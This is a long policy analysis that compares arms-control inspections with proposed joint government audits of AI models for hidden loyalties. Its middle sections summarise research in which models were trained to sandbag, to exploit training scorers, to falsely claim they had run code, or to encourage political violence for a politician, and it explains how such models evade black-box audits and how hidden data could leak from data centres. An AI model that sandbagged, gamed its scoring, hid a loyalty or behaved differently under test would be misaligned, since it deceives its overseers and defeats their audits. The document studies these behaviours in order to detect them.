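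It was hard to search for weapons without learning how to reach Saddam. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting him. In recordings of his meetings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether accepting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Almost all the inspections that Iraq obstructed involved the palaces, the Special Security Office or similar places.

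In October 1997 Iraq demanded that UNSCOM's American inspectors leave. It expelled them in November, and UNSCOM withdrew most of the others in response. The Americans returned about a week later, after Russia mediated. Excluding Americans would have given Iraq only limited protection, since inspectors from other countries could also have passed information to Washington. UNSCOM left Iraq for good in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes.

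Iraq had weapons programmes to hide in the early years. Coe and Vaynman write that it concealed most of its biological programme until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995, although inspectors had already forced a partial admission that summer. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, but it went on obstructing inspections. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, which contributed to the invasion of 2003. Iraq probably had motives besides protecting Saddam, because it also had reason to doubt that full cooperation would ever end the sanctions.

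In theory, a neutral inspectorate can avoid the conflict between transparency and security by reporting only whether a state has complied and keeping everything else to itself. UNSCOM was supposed to be neutral, but that did not protect Iraq's security once American intelligence had access to UNSCOM's teams.

### How New START inspections ended

The United States and Russia paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the Covid-19 pandemic and had not resumed them when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. When Washington tried to restart them that August, Russia exempted all its sites, although the two governments had agreed that exemptions should be rare. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New START Treaty*, Russia justified this by saying that travel restrictions gave American inspectors an unfair advantage. Washington answered that Russian inspectors could still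 travel.

The joint commission could have dealt with the problems over visas and flights, but in November 2022 Moscow postponed the commission's meeting, the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports. On 31 January 2023 the State Department for the first time accused Russia of violating New START, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses Russia of violating terms of nuclear arms control treaty* (2023). The violation was Russia's refusal to allow inspections. The department thought Russia had probably been below the warhead limit at the end of 2022, and said any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

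President Putin suspended Russia's participation three weeks later. He complained that the West had helped Ukraine attack Russian bomber bases and now wanted to inspect such bases. This concern had some basis, since an inspector might have noticed something useful to Ukraine. But it does not explain why Russia also avoided the joint commission, where it could have asked for safer procedures.

In earlier disputes, the Soviet Union and Russia had offered inspectors an alternative. Soviet officials blocked the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk in 1990, but they opened the canister instead and met American experts to resolve their objections. When Russia kept SS-25 launchers outside their declared areas, it eventually let inspectors visit the new location. In 2022 Russia offered no alternative and put off the talks, which suggests that the main obstacle was political. The INF inspections had ended on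 the date set in the treaty, without any refusal, and the START I inspections ended because the treaty expired before its successor was ready.

After the suspension, Russia said it would keep to New START's numerical limits but stopped sending the notifications the treaty required. According to The Washington Times (2023), the United States stopped sending its own notifications about missiles and launchers in June 2023 but continued to give notice of ballistic missile launches. Each government had to rely on its satellites and other intelligence for the information it no longer received. When the treaty expired in February 2026, American inspectors had not visited a Russian nuclear base for almost six years.

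## Access and equipment for a joint audit of an AI model

Washington and Moscow had more than 30 years of practice at inspecting each other's missiles when the visits stopped in 2020. Governments have no such practice with AI models, so they would have to base a joint audit on laboratory experiments and equipment designs, most of them published in 2025 and 2026.

A government that wants to know whether a model is safe to rely on has at least three claims to check, and each requires different evidence. The claims are that the audited model is the one in use (identity), that the developer trained it as declared (training), and that the model has no hidden loyalty (loyalty).

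| Claim | What auditors must examine | What this could reveal to a rival | What could make the answer false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Fingerprints of the weights and software, at the audit and on the machines that serve users | Little beyond the number and location of those machines | A machine that reports one model and runs another, or machines nobody declared |
| Training | Data, code, logs and saved intermediate versions, with some steps run again | Much of what a competitor needs to build a similar model | Incomplete records, or further training the developer left out |
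| Loyalty | Answers to many questions, and preferably the weights, training data and earlier versions | What the model can do and where it is weak | Behaviour that differs between tests and real use, or a loyalty the auditors never looked for |

An audit that finds no secret loyalty means little if the developer then deploys a different model. Training records also matter, because planting a loyalty requires interfering with the training process. *How do intentional secret loyalties differ from other schemer motivations?* points out that this interference can leave traces in logs, data, code history and the differences between versions of the weights. Auditors who see only the finished model don't have this evidence.

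The host will want to protect its training data and code most, because they could help a rival build a competing model, whereas a fingerprint reveals almost nothing. Coe and Vaynman argue that in arms control, the access that makes cheating easier to detect can also make the host less secure, and the same is true of AI audits.

### How a model differs from a missile

New START inspectors took notes home from missile bases, but an inspector who took home a copy of an AI model's weights could run the model, alter it or search it for weaknesses. The weights of a large model might take up a terabyte, which fits on a drive smaller than a phone. The host can load them onto a computer that stays in the building, but it has to control everything that leaves.

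After an audit, a developer can replace the model on its servers with a few commands, whereas adding a warhead to an inspected missile took heavy equipment and a trained crew. Developers often have legitimate reasons to replace a model, such as fixing errors. An audit therefore covers only one exact set of weights, and the governments would have to decide which later changes required a new audit.

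An AI model may also behave differently when it is inspected, whereas a missile's warhead count stays the same. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that leading models can sometimes recognize a test and change their behaviour. This makes good behaviour in an audit weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. Auditors could make their tests look like ordinary work, but the most realistic material would be real conversations, which users expect the host to keep private.

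### Experiments with planted objectives

The best evidence on whether auditors can find a hidden loyalty comes from experiments in which some researchers plant an objective in a model and others look for it. In 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, ran such an experiment. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in the automated scoring used in training, even when this made its answers worse.

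*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the model's objective. The successful teams could study the weights and training data, while the fourth could only exchange messages with the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that asking the model about its objective never worked under realistic conditions. Tools that break down a model's internal activity into recognizable features could reveal the objective.

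This result was encouraging for auditors with deep access. But every team audited a model that had a problem, so the experiment could not show how often auditors would report a problem in a model that had none.

Taylor and colleagues tested this in a game run with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they hid their abilities in tests, and the other three did not sandbag but had odd behaviors meant to confuse the auditors. The auditing team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to question the models and examine their internal activity. It classified only one model correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and wrongly concluding that the other three were sandbagging.

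The auditors then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models further. Training on one example of a correct test answer was enough to restore a sandbagging model's full performance, which exposed the one they had missed. But the same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, and the auditors still classified only two of the five models correctly.

Sandbagging is a different problem from loyalty, and one team's work on a few models cannot give a reliable error rate. The models that were not sandbagging were also unusually misleading. The false accusations still matter, because one could damage an agreement between rival governments more than a missed violation would.

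*AuditBench* offers a larger sample of 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues trained each model to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit to it. One of the behaviours was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, which is close to what a rival government might look for. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses and succeeded if any of them was right.

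The agent succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent by using a second AI model to write many varied texts for the audited model to continue. Tools that examined the model's internals helped in some cases but did worse overall than the best of the other tools. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across all the tools, it was 51.3 per cent for the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent for the hardest.

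The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model by the standards of late 2026, and might do better with a stronger model. But ten guesses is generous, and behaviours planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than those that develop over a whole training run.

### Looking for a hidden loyalty

Researchers usually call hidden loyalties "secret loyalties". *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* describes a deployed model that consulted a particular person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, its developer, xAI, said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of its own origins. Auditors could therefore find that a model is biased towards someone even though nobody planted the bias.

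Lamerton and Roger planted a loyalty to one politician in three sizes of Qwen, an open Chinese model. They trained the models to encourage extreme acts that would benefit the politician, such as political violence, but only with users who already held extreme views. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of conversations that met the conditions, no more than 2.5 per cent of conversations with other users, and no more than 1 per cent of conversations about other politicians.

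The auditors could question the models but not examine their weights. They tried five standard techniques, such as asking directly or writing the start of an answer for the model to continue. None of the 3,150 attempts without the politician's name succeeded, whether the auditors knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty or also knew what kind of user triggered it. With the name, the best technique worked 17 per cent of the time on one model, and most techniques did not work at all.

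A rival government would at least have its own list of people the model might be loyal to, such as the host country's leader or the head of the company. Testing 100 names with 50 possible triggers, at 20 conversations per combination, would take 100,000 conversations. A government might be able to afford that, but it would find nothing if the right person or trigger was missing from its lists. It would also need to compare the results with those from a model that had not been trained to be loyal. When Lamerton and Roger gave an automated auditor both the name and the trigger, even the smallest such model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 per cent of conversations.

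Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model read 100 random training conversations and rate how worrying each one was. When 12.5 per cent of the data was planted, five of the seven conversations with the worst rating were planted. When about 3 per cent was planted, one of the three worst-rated conversations was. These are small numbers, but auditors need only one such conversation to start an investigation. Data that looks clean is not enough to clear a model, however, because other researchers have passed traits to models through data that seemed harmless.

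*AI Integrity* (2026) concludes that questioning a model is not enough for national security purposes, and recommends both examining its internals and auditing its training data. But access to the weights does not guarantee a better result. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested 108 models trained on data that was corrupted for one task. Auditors compared each model's output with that of the version before this training, and ranked the corrupted task among their top three suspects for 73 models. Two measures of internal activity ranked it that high for only 25 and 29 models.

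The auditors found every corrupted task with the internal measures when they could compare the model with others trained on clean data, but auditors would rarely have such models. In a joint audit, an earlier version of the model would therefore be worth requesting along with the final weights. The host might object, since comparing the two versions would show what the later training had achieved.

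*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, November 2026) describes a method that could help when auditors suspect a behaviour but do not know what triggers it. The method is to train the model on blatant examples of the behaviour while letting only a small part of its adjustable numbers change. A model that already has the hidden behaviour learns to show it more readily than one that does not.

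One test used a Qwen model known to sometimes claim falsely that it had run code. When only 5 per cent of the adjustable numbers were free to change, the score was 64 per cent of what it was with all of them free. The figure was zero for two behaviours the model was not known to have. The method also distinguished between the models in five specially trained pairs, which ten standard questioning techniques could not do.

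The host's machine could do the training on a temporary copy, so auditors would not have to see the weights. They would still have to guess the behaviour. Kane and colleagues also did not test loyalty to a politician or a state, or try the method in a realistic audit. For now, auditors can report which loyalties they looked for, how they looked and what they found, but they cannot certify that a model has none.

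### The audit computer as a shared instrument

The computer that runs these tests must hold both the host's weights and the inspecting party's questions. Like a radiation detector at a missile base, it needs authentication, so that the inspecting party knows the answers come from the declared model, and certification, so that the host knows the computer reveals nothing else.

The chips are the hardest part to check. A warhead detector can be designed without a processor, but a large AI model needs chips with billions of transistors. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey which found that no single technique for verifying that a chip contains nothing malicious gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. Choosing at random among duplicate machines would not help if every chip of that type had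 the same flaw.

It may be more practical to accept a machine that neither side fully trusts and isolate it. The machine would stay in the host's building, in a shielded room with no network connection, under both sides' seals and cameras. After the audit, the host could destroy every part that had held the weights. These measures would make certification much easier, but inspectors could take home only unused duplicates, not the machine used in the audit. The British–Norwegian information barrier had the same weakness.

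Software is easier to check. Both sides can read the same source code, compile it separately and compare the resulting programs bit by bit, although some of the code that runs AI chips is the chip maker's trade secret. The inspecting party could supply the program that tests the model and scores its answers, and the host could supply the one that controls what leaves the room.

The inspecting party should also write the questions but withhold them until the host has made its declaration, as with warhead counts under New START. The host would declare a fingerprint of the weights, which would commit it to one model. It would see the questions only afterward, so it could not train that model to pass. The host would then need time to check that answering them would not reveal military secrets. Each later audit would need new questions. This sequence is an inference from the treaty, not a published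 proposal.

Several methods could give both sides more confidence in the results.

| Method | What the inspecting party must authenticate | What the host must certify | Maturity in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed machine | It runs the agreed programs on the declared weights | No part that held the weights leaves intact | Familiar parts, but a new use |
| Fingerprint of the weights | It comes from the weights actually in use | The program releases only the fingerprint | Mature for files, less so for running models |
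| Attested hardware | The chip's design and secret key are sound | The protected area does not leak | On sale, but doubtful against a hostile state |
| Duplicate runs | At least one machine is free of tampering | The visitors' machine keeps no copy | Feasible for test questions, very costly for full training |
| Rerunning samples of training | The host fixed its records before learning which samples it would have to show | The data stays inside the machine | Research stage |
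| Zero-knowledge proof | The proof covers the right claim | The proof reveals nothing else | Possible, but expensive |
| Agreed outputs only | The answer follows from the test | The output is too small to carry secrets | Warhead prototypes exist, but loyalty tests are harder to reduce to one answer |

### Matching the audited model to the deployed one

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number calculated from a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a number of up to 78 digits from a file of any size. Changing a single weight produces a completely different number, and nobody can recover the weights from the number. The host can therefore identify its model without revealing the weights, and each side can check the calculation with its own program.

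Harmless changes also alter the fingerprint. For example, developers often round a model's weights to make it run faster. The host would have to declare each such version, and the audit computer could repeat the rounding to confirm that the host had changed nothing else.

Showing that a distant server is running the fingerprinted model is harder. One possible solution is attested hardware, in which a protected area of the chip records which program and weights have been loaded, then signs a report with a secret key. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has such an area. According to MIRI's *Summary* of ways to verify AI agreements, this could reveal an attempt to submit for testing a weaker model than the one in use.

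But the inspecting party must trust the chip's maker, which could be a company from the rival country. MIRI, a research institute that favours international limits on AI, warns that existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says that using this technology to verify treaties still "requires R&D".

Cankaya and colleagues propose a system that works without a chip both sides trust. A device on every data line in and out of a data centre would calculate fingerprints of the traffic and send only these to the inspecting party. A glass splitter in the cable would give the host an identical copy of what the device sent, so the host could check that nothing else was leaving. Later, the inspecting party would pick fingerprints at random, and the host would have to produce the matching data in a secure facility. A computer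 there would repeat the work to check whether the declared model gave the same answer.

Random checks take much less effort at a data centre than at a missile base. By checking 3,200 random records, inspectors would have a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that misreported one record in 1,000, however many records there were. If the host misreported one in a million, the chance would be 0.3 per cent. Sampling could therefore show that a data centre nearly always used the audited model, but not that every user got it.

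Nobody has yet tested the full system in hardware. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to take a small team of engineers a few months. They estimate that, in the worst case, hidden data could still leave a very large data centre at 40 megabits a second, fast enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Most of this leakage comes from small variations in the model's answers, so it would shrink if the computer could reproduce those answers exactly.

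### Running the work twice

Being able to repeat a computation exactly would also help inside the audit room. If each government brought its own computer and both gave the same answers, the result could be false only if both machines had matching faults. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that this kind of check works as long as one of the machines reports correct results.

AI chips round their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can slightly change the result. Cankaya and colleagues report that a model's answers can already match bit for bit when the hardware, software and number of requests processed together are the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published code that makes this easier. Two governments with different chips might have to accept small differences, and would need to agree beforehand how large these could be.

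Repeating an entire training run would take about as much computing as the original. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a check that needs less, for fine-tuning, the further training that adapts an existing model. The developer records fingerprints at many points during fine-tuning. The auditor then picks some of the steps between these points, reruns them in protected hardware and compares the results, allowing for rounding.

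If the last recorded fingerprint matched the deployed model, that would show the developer had not trained it further. But the check would confirm only that the developer followed its records. A model trained as recorded on data that instilled a hidden loyalty would pass, so auditors would still have to examine the data.

Measuring a data centre's electricity use is less intrusive, but *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) points out that a power meter alone cannot confirm that the declared computation took place. A zero-knowledge proof could give much stronger evidence. It would let the host prove that an answer came from the fingerprinted weights without revealing them, and the inspecting party would not have to trust the host's chips. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* identifies the resources needed to produce such proofs as the main problem.

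*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed these methods at a meeting in May 2026. But even a perfect proof that an answer came from a particular model would not show whether the model is loyal to someone.

### How much an answer gives away

An information barrier could reduce the result of an audit to yes or no. This works well for checking a model's identity, because two fingerprints either match or do not. It also protects the weights, because a thousand yes-or-no answers reveal at most 1,000 bits, while a terabyte of weights contains eight trillion.

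Full transcripts reveal more. AI models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and in one of the Qwen models each token carries at most about 17 bits. Ten million tokens could therefore hold about 21 megabytes, still a tiny fraction of the size of the weights. But a rival could use the transcripts to train an imitation or to learn what information about weapons the model can provide, so the host would have reason to limit them.

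A simple yes or no is much less useful for judging loyalty. In *AuditBench*, the agent often succeeded by following up a clue. Some models were secretly sceptical of AI regulation, and in one group of these the agent discovered this in only one of 16 attempts by conversation alone. When it could also see which ideas were active inside the model, it noticed several related to regulation, asked about them and succeeded in eight of 16 attempts. Auditors who received only a score would be unable to follow up clues like this. They would also be unable to tell a loyalty from a harmless quirk, which Taylor and colleagues' auditors found difficult even with full transcripts.

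A possible compromise is to put an AI auditor inside the sealed machine, where it could question the model freely and release only a short verdict. *AuditBench* shows that an AI agent can do such work, though not reliably. Using one in a joint audit is an inference from that research. The AI auditor might have a hidden loyalty of its own, so each government would probably want to bring one it had trained. The host would then have to make sure that the visitors' auditor could not hide secrets in its verdict.

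### Weaknesses in cryptography

Fingerprints and signed reports are only as reliable as the cryptography behind them. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies had found them separately while testing unreleased AI models. The companies did not name the affected methods. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

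The advice to switch suggests that the problem is in older methods for signing messages and exchanging keys. Fingerprints are probably safe, because one of the post-quantum standards relies entirely on the same kind of hash function, though the statement does not say so directly. As a precaution, the parties could fingerprint each model with two unrelated methods, so that a host would have to defeat both to pass off one model as another.

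Signatures are a more urgent concern. Attested chips sign their reports with keys that the manufacturer built in, and some chips already in use may be unable to switch to a new signing method. If a host could forge these signatures, other governments could not trust a report that its servers were running the audited model. Someone could also forge records of past audits, unless each government had kept its own copy.

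The companies told the US government about the weaknesses, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. In a joint audit, Chinese officials would have to assume that the Americans might know of attacks that China did not, so they would have good reason to insist on post-quantum signatures and a safeguard that did not depend on cryptography. For example, the host could keep a copy of the audited weights in its own building, in a container sealed by both sides. If anyone later doubted a fingerprint, the two governments could open the container together and compare that copy with the deployed model, bit by bit.

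## Choosing auditors and settling disputes in a joint AI audit

After agreeing on the equipment for a joint audit, two governments would still have to decide who could use it and what would happen if their teams drew different conclusions from the same test. No governments have agreed on rules for this. Arms control treaties offer a starting point, but the treaties between Washington and Moscow were written for weapons that the host state owned, and each side could name hundreds of inspectors. An AI model usually belongs to a company, and few people know how to search one for a hidden loyalty.

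### National teams or a new agency

Governments could send their own auditors or create an international agency. In April 2026 several teams of researchers studied who checked compliance with earlier agreements, using a database maintained by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, counted 99 mechanisms for checking compliance. Of the 61 in bilateral agreements, 58 (95 per cent) had the parties inspect each other. Of those in multilateral agreements, 53 per cent did so, while 26 per cent relied on a body that the treaty created and 21 per cent on an existing outside body.

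Chennery and colleagues report 31 agreements, as do Wan, Miars and colleagues in *Trust but Quantify*. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari report 33 for the same 99 mechanisms in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*. The lower number is probably right, since two teams report it. The percentages are based on mechanisms, so they are the same with either number, but a treaty with many mechanisms affects them more than a treaty with one. Washington and Moscow signed many of the bilateral agreements, so the 95 per cent partly reflects the practices of those two governments.

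Wan and colleagues scored the agreements from 0 to 100 on how much verification they required. START I scored highest at 58.7, followed by New START at 56.8 and the INF Treaty at 53.7. The Biological Weapons Convention, which almost every country has joined, scored 18.8. Wan and colleagues attribute the high scores to symmetry between the superpowers, which had the same reasons to demand strict checks and the same ability to insist on them. The scores depend on weights the team chose and don't measure whether a treaty worked.

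Andersson Sundén and colleagues think a multilateral AI treaty would need a new inspectorate. Many countries cannot easily organize hundreds of mutual inspections, and a government would find it harder to dismiss an agency's findings as politically motivated than another country's. They would model the inspectorate on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), whose inspectors visit private chemical plants. It would monitor computing continuously and send inspectors when something looked wrong. Some inspections would start automatically, because states rarely accuse a country that has a powerful protector. Chennery and colleagues would begin with each government overseeing the laboratories in its own country, and prepare an international inspectorate for later.

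For two rivals, national teams are the easier choice. Each government trusts its own experts, and the two don't have to agree on who runs an agency, a dispute that helped to defeat the test-ban talks. But other countries would have little reason to believe the result.

### An American model and two teams

Suppose the United States and China agree that each may audit one of the other's models every year. The first model comes from an American company. Ten Chinese auditors travel to the company's site and examine the model alongside ten US government auditors. Both teams want to know whether the model has a hidden loyalty to an American official or to the head of the company. Six months later, the two governments audit a Chinese model under the same rules.

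| Step | Rule in the example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Lists | Each government names 40 auditors in advance, eight for each of five skills | Inference from the treaty lists, which had no minimum for each skill |
| Deadline | The host answers within 20 days, and silence counts as acceptance | Inference from START I and the IAEA's Additional Protocol |
| Refusals with a reason | Indictment, conviction, expulsion, an earlier breach of the rules or a current tie to a competitor | Inference from New START, with the tie to a competitor added |
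| Refusals without a reason | No more than two for each skill | Inference, without a direct precedent |
| The company's duties | National law requires the company to cooperate | Published proposal by Daley for records of computing use; extending it to audits is an inference |
| Escorts | Officials accompany the auditors, and company engineers operate the computers | Inference from New START and the Magna plant |
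| Report | Both sides sign one record of the tests and add separate statements | Inference from New START |
| Disputes | Experts from both sides meet within 14 days, then a joint commission takes over | Inference from the INF Treaty and New START |
| Secret evidence | A panel that both sides trust studies it and releases only its conclusions | Published proposal by Daley for testing verification methods; using it in a disputed audit is an inference |

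### Enough names for every skill

The auditors would need to question the model, study its internal activity, read its training data and code, and secure the computer. They would also need to know American politics well enough to recognize a bias. China therefore sends two specialists in each of these five skills.

New START teams of up to ten came from lists of 300. Few governments could name 300 people able to audit a leading AI model, so a shorter list needs enough specialists in each skill to cover refusals and absences. Suppose a team needs two specialists in each of five skills, and the list has eight names for each skill, of which the host can refuse two. If each of the remaining six has a 70 per cent chance of being free to travel on a given date, the chance that at least two are free is about 99 per cent for one skill and 95 per cent for all five. If the list had only six names for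 each skill, two refusals would leave four, and the chance of a full team would fall to 65 per cent.

The limit on refusals for each skill matters more than the total. The host can refuse two auditors in each of five skills, or ten in all. If it could use those ten refusals in any skill, it could reject all eight specialists in the model's internal activity. Iran did something similar when it removed experienced enrichment inspectors while continuing to accept others.

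The deadline has to be short because AI capabilities advance in cycles of 6 to 24 months, according to an estimate by Andersson Sundén and colleagues. The Additional Protocol gives a state three months to reject an inspector, which could be half the useful life of a model. Clearing the lists in advance, as the US–Soviet treaties did, would keep the background checks from delaying any particular audit.

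Recruiting auditors for the lists would be harder than getting the lists approved. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. Forty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $20 million a year, which a large government could afford. At $3 million each, they would cost $120 million.

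But higher pay would not keep the auditors' skills up to date. Someone who left a leading laboratory for a full-time inspection job might fall behind within a year or two. Argentina and Brazil avoid this by letting most of their inspectors keep their regular jobs in national nuclear institutions. AI auditors could work at universities or government institutes and join an audit when their government needed them. A government could also list experts from third countries as auditors, although the INF Treaty required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them.

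### Whom the host could refuse

The treaty grounds for refusing an inspector would apply to AI auditors with little change. For example, the United States could reject a Chinese engineer whom an American court had convicted of stealing trade secrets, but it could not reject one for having worked in Chinese intelligence.

The American company would also worry that an auditor employed by a Chinese AI developer could learn how the company trained its model and use this in their own work. Currently working for a competitor, or owning shares in one, should therefore be grounds for refusing an auditor. Banning everyone who had ever worked for a competitor would go too far, because leading developers employ many of the people with the right skills.

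The auditors could also promise not to join an AI developer for, say, 18 months after an audit. But only the Chinese government could enforce this promise on people who had returned to China, and it might want its own companies to benefit. Limiting what the auditors could see would protect the audited company more.

Allowing refusals without a reason protects intelligence sources. If American agents learned from a secret source that a proposed auditor worked for Chinese intelligence, giving that reason could expose the source. START I allowed such refusals for factory monitors, the inspectors who stayed longest. An AI auditor might stay only a few weeks but could go home remembering a valuable training method. After accepting an auditor, the host could demand their removal only for a stated reason, such as a breach of the rules. The audit would then pause until an equally qualified replacement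 arrived.

Some of the work might not require a person to see the secrets. An article in Lawfare points out that software can be written to keep only what a task requires, and that both sides can inspect it line by line, which is impossible with a human inspector. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated this by processing private data from several organizations with code that all three could inspect.

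Shared code would help most with tests the auditors could write in advance. It could reduce the number of people who need to see secrets, but following up odd answers would still require experts whom the host has reason to fear.

### The company as host

Private companies have hosted a rival state's inspectors before, but the Soviet monitors at the Hercules plant in Magna never went inside the plant. AI auditors would examine the model itself and perhaps the records of how the company built it.

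The company would not be a party to the agreement, so American law would have to require it to cooperate. Daley proposes a similar arrangement for monitoring computing power, in which national law would bind laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of large computing clusters. Daley also points out that these organizations have different secrets and incentives. A chip maker might accept an audit that exposed only the AI company's code, but object if the auditors asked how its processor worked.

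Only the US government should be able to refuse an auditor. The company could send objections to the government, but if it could refuse auditors itself, it could delay an audit for commercial reasons and leave the US government to explain the breach to the Chinese government.

The interests of the company and its government might also differ. A state knows how many warheads are at its own missile base, but the US government might not know whether an American company's model had a hidden loyalty to the company's chief executive. If the model had such a loyalty, the American auditors would have as much reason to find it as the Chinese auditors. If the model were loyal to the president, the company and the American auditors might both want to conceal it.

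Because the Chinese auditors could not know in advance which situation they were in, they would have to choose some of the tests on their own, and both teams would have to watch the company's engineers enter every command. The company would also have to list its saved versions of the model and its training files before the auditors chose which to examine, much as Russia declared its warheads before the Americans chose a missile.

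A leak would also hurt the company more than the government that had signed the agreement. If auditors had the same immunity as START I inspectors, an American court could not punish one who stole a training method. The US government could expel the auditor and remove their name from the list, but the company would still have lost its advantage. The government would probably have to promise compensation in advance, and the two sides would then need a way to estimate what a secret was worth.

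### When the teams disagree

The teams' first disagreement is likely to be about statistics. Suppose they test the model on 100 prominent Americans, with 200 conversations about each. In comparison models with no known loyalty, 5 per cent of such conversations contain an answer that unduly protects or praises the person, so the auditors expect about ten such conversations for each name. For one cabinet member they find 18. The Chinese team considers this evidence that the model is loyal to that person, but the American team attributes it to chance.

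For any one person, chance would produce 18 or more of these answers about 1.2 per cent of the time. But with 100 people, the probability that at least one will reach 18 is 70 per cent. If the teams had agreed beforehand to investigate only names with 22 or more, the risk of a false alarm across the whole audit would have been about 5 per cent. A loyalty that raised the rate to 15 per cent would still produce 22 or more of these answers about 95 per cent of the time.

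These figures depend on each conversation being independent and on the comparison models being a fair standard. They do not cover a loyalty that appears only with certain users, which the auditors might never trigger. Still, an agreed limit would prevent many arguments. START I's limit for neutron counts worked the same way.

The teams could settle the case of the cabinet member by running 1,000 new conversations. They should find about 50 suspicious answers if the true rate is 5 per cent, or about 90 if it is 9 per cent, the rate found in the first test. Chance would hardly ever produce such a large difference.

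Confirming a bias would start a harder dispute over its cause. The company might blame newspaper articles in the training data, and the Chinese auditors might suspect that somebody had planted the bias. The auditors would want to see the training records, and the company might refuse. An AI agreement could require a host that refused one check to offer another that addressed the same question, as Soviet officials did when they opened a canister at Votkinsk. For example, the company might let a program both sides had agreed on search its training data for the cabinet member's name and show the auditors only the matching passages.

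The audit record would list the loyalties the auditors looked for, the number of attempts, the results, and every test the host refused. As in the missile treaties, an American escort would sign it without accepting China's interpretation. Each team would then add its own conclusions, and the company could add a reply.

If the teams still disagreed, each government would send experts to the site within 14 days. The experts at Votkinsk needed only five days. Anything these new experts could not resolve would go to the joint commission, where the two governments would have equal votes. Until then, both governments would call the matter an unexplained result, not a violation.

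The effect of a deadlock would depend on what the company could do in the meantime. If it had to withdraw the model, China could stop an American product just by objecting, and the United States could retaliate at the next audit. If the company faced no restrictions, the United States could wait out every complaint. As a compromise, the company could keep selling the model at home, but neither government would call it cleared, and China could refuse to use it for anything the agreement covered.

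A chair from a third country could break the tie. Britain might volunteer, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham has presented it as an honest broker for a global AI agreement (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). China might not accept a close American ally as chair, and either government might object, as Khrushchev did, to a third party deciding a question of its security.

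### What AI companies already allow

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators much deeper access. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced in October 2026 that it had given employee-like access to six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Anthropic compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. It cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

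In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask it to delay publication.

These arrangements show that companies can admit outsiders without giving them unlimited access, and they provide a ready model for redaction without a veto. But the companies agreed to these evaluators, whereas a rival government would insist on choosing its own. It would also want to see the redacted text, because it could not otherwise tell whether a missing paragraph contained a training method or evidence of a loyalty.

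A joint audit could produce a full report for both governments and a public version from which the company had removed trade secrets. The company would have to mark each removal and could not alter the conclusions. New START was stricter, allowing inspectors to disclose their findings only if both governments consented. Complete secrecy would suit an AI audit less well, because companies and users in other countries might also depend on the model.

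Governments have less experience testing AI models together, and most of it is between allies. In 2024 the American and British AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. Because the two governments were close partners and Anthropic had agreed to the test, it gave them more practice with the technical work than with the politics.

China might first have to decide who would do the auditing. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that China has no evaluator of advanced AI with clear authority. The United States and China have already had trouble matching their delegations. At talks in Geneva in May 2024, the United States sent technical experts, while China's delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent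 AI risks*.

### Secrecy, politics and the case for starting early

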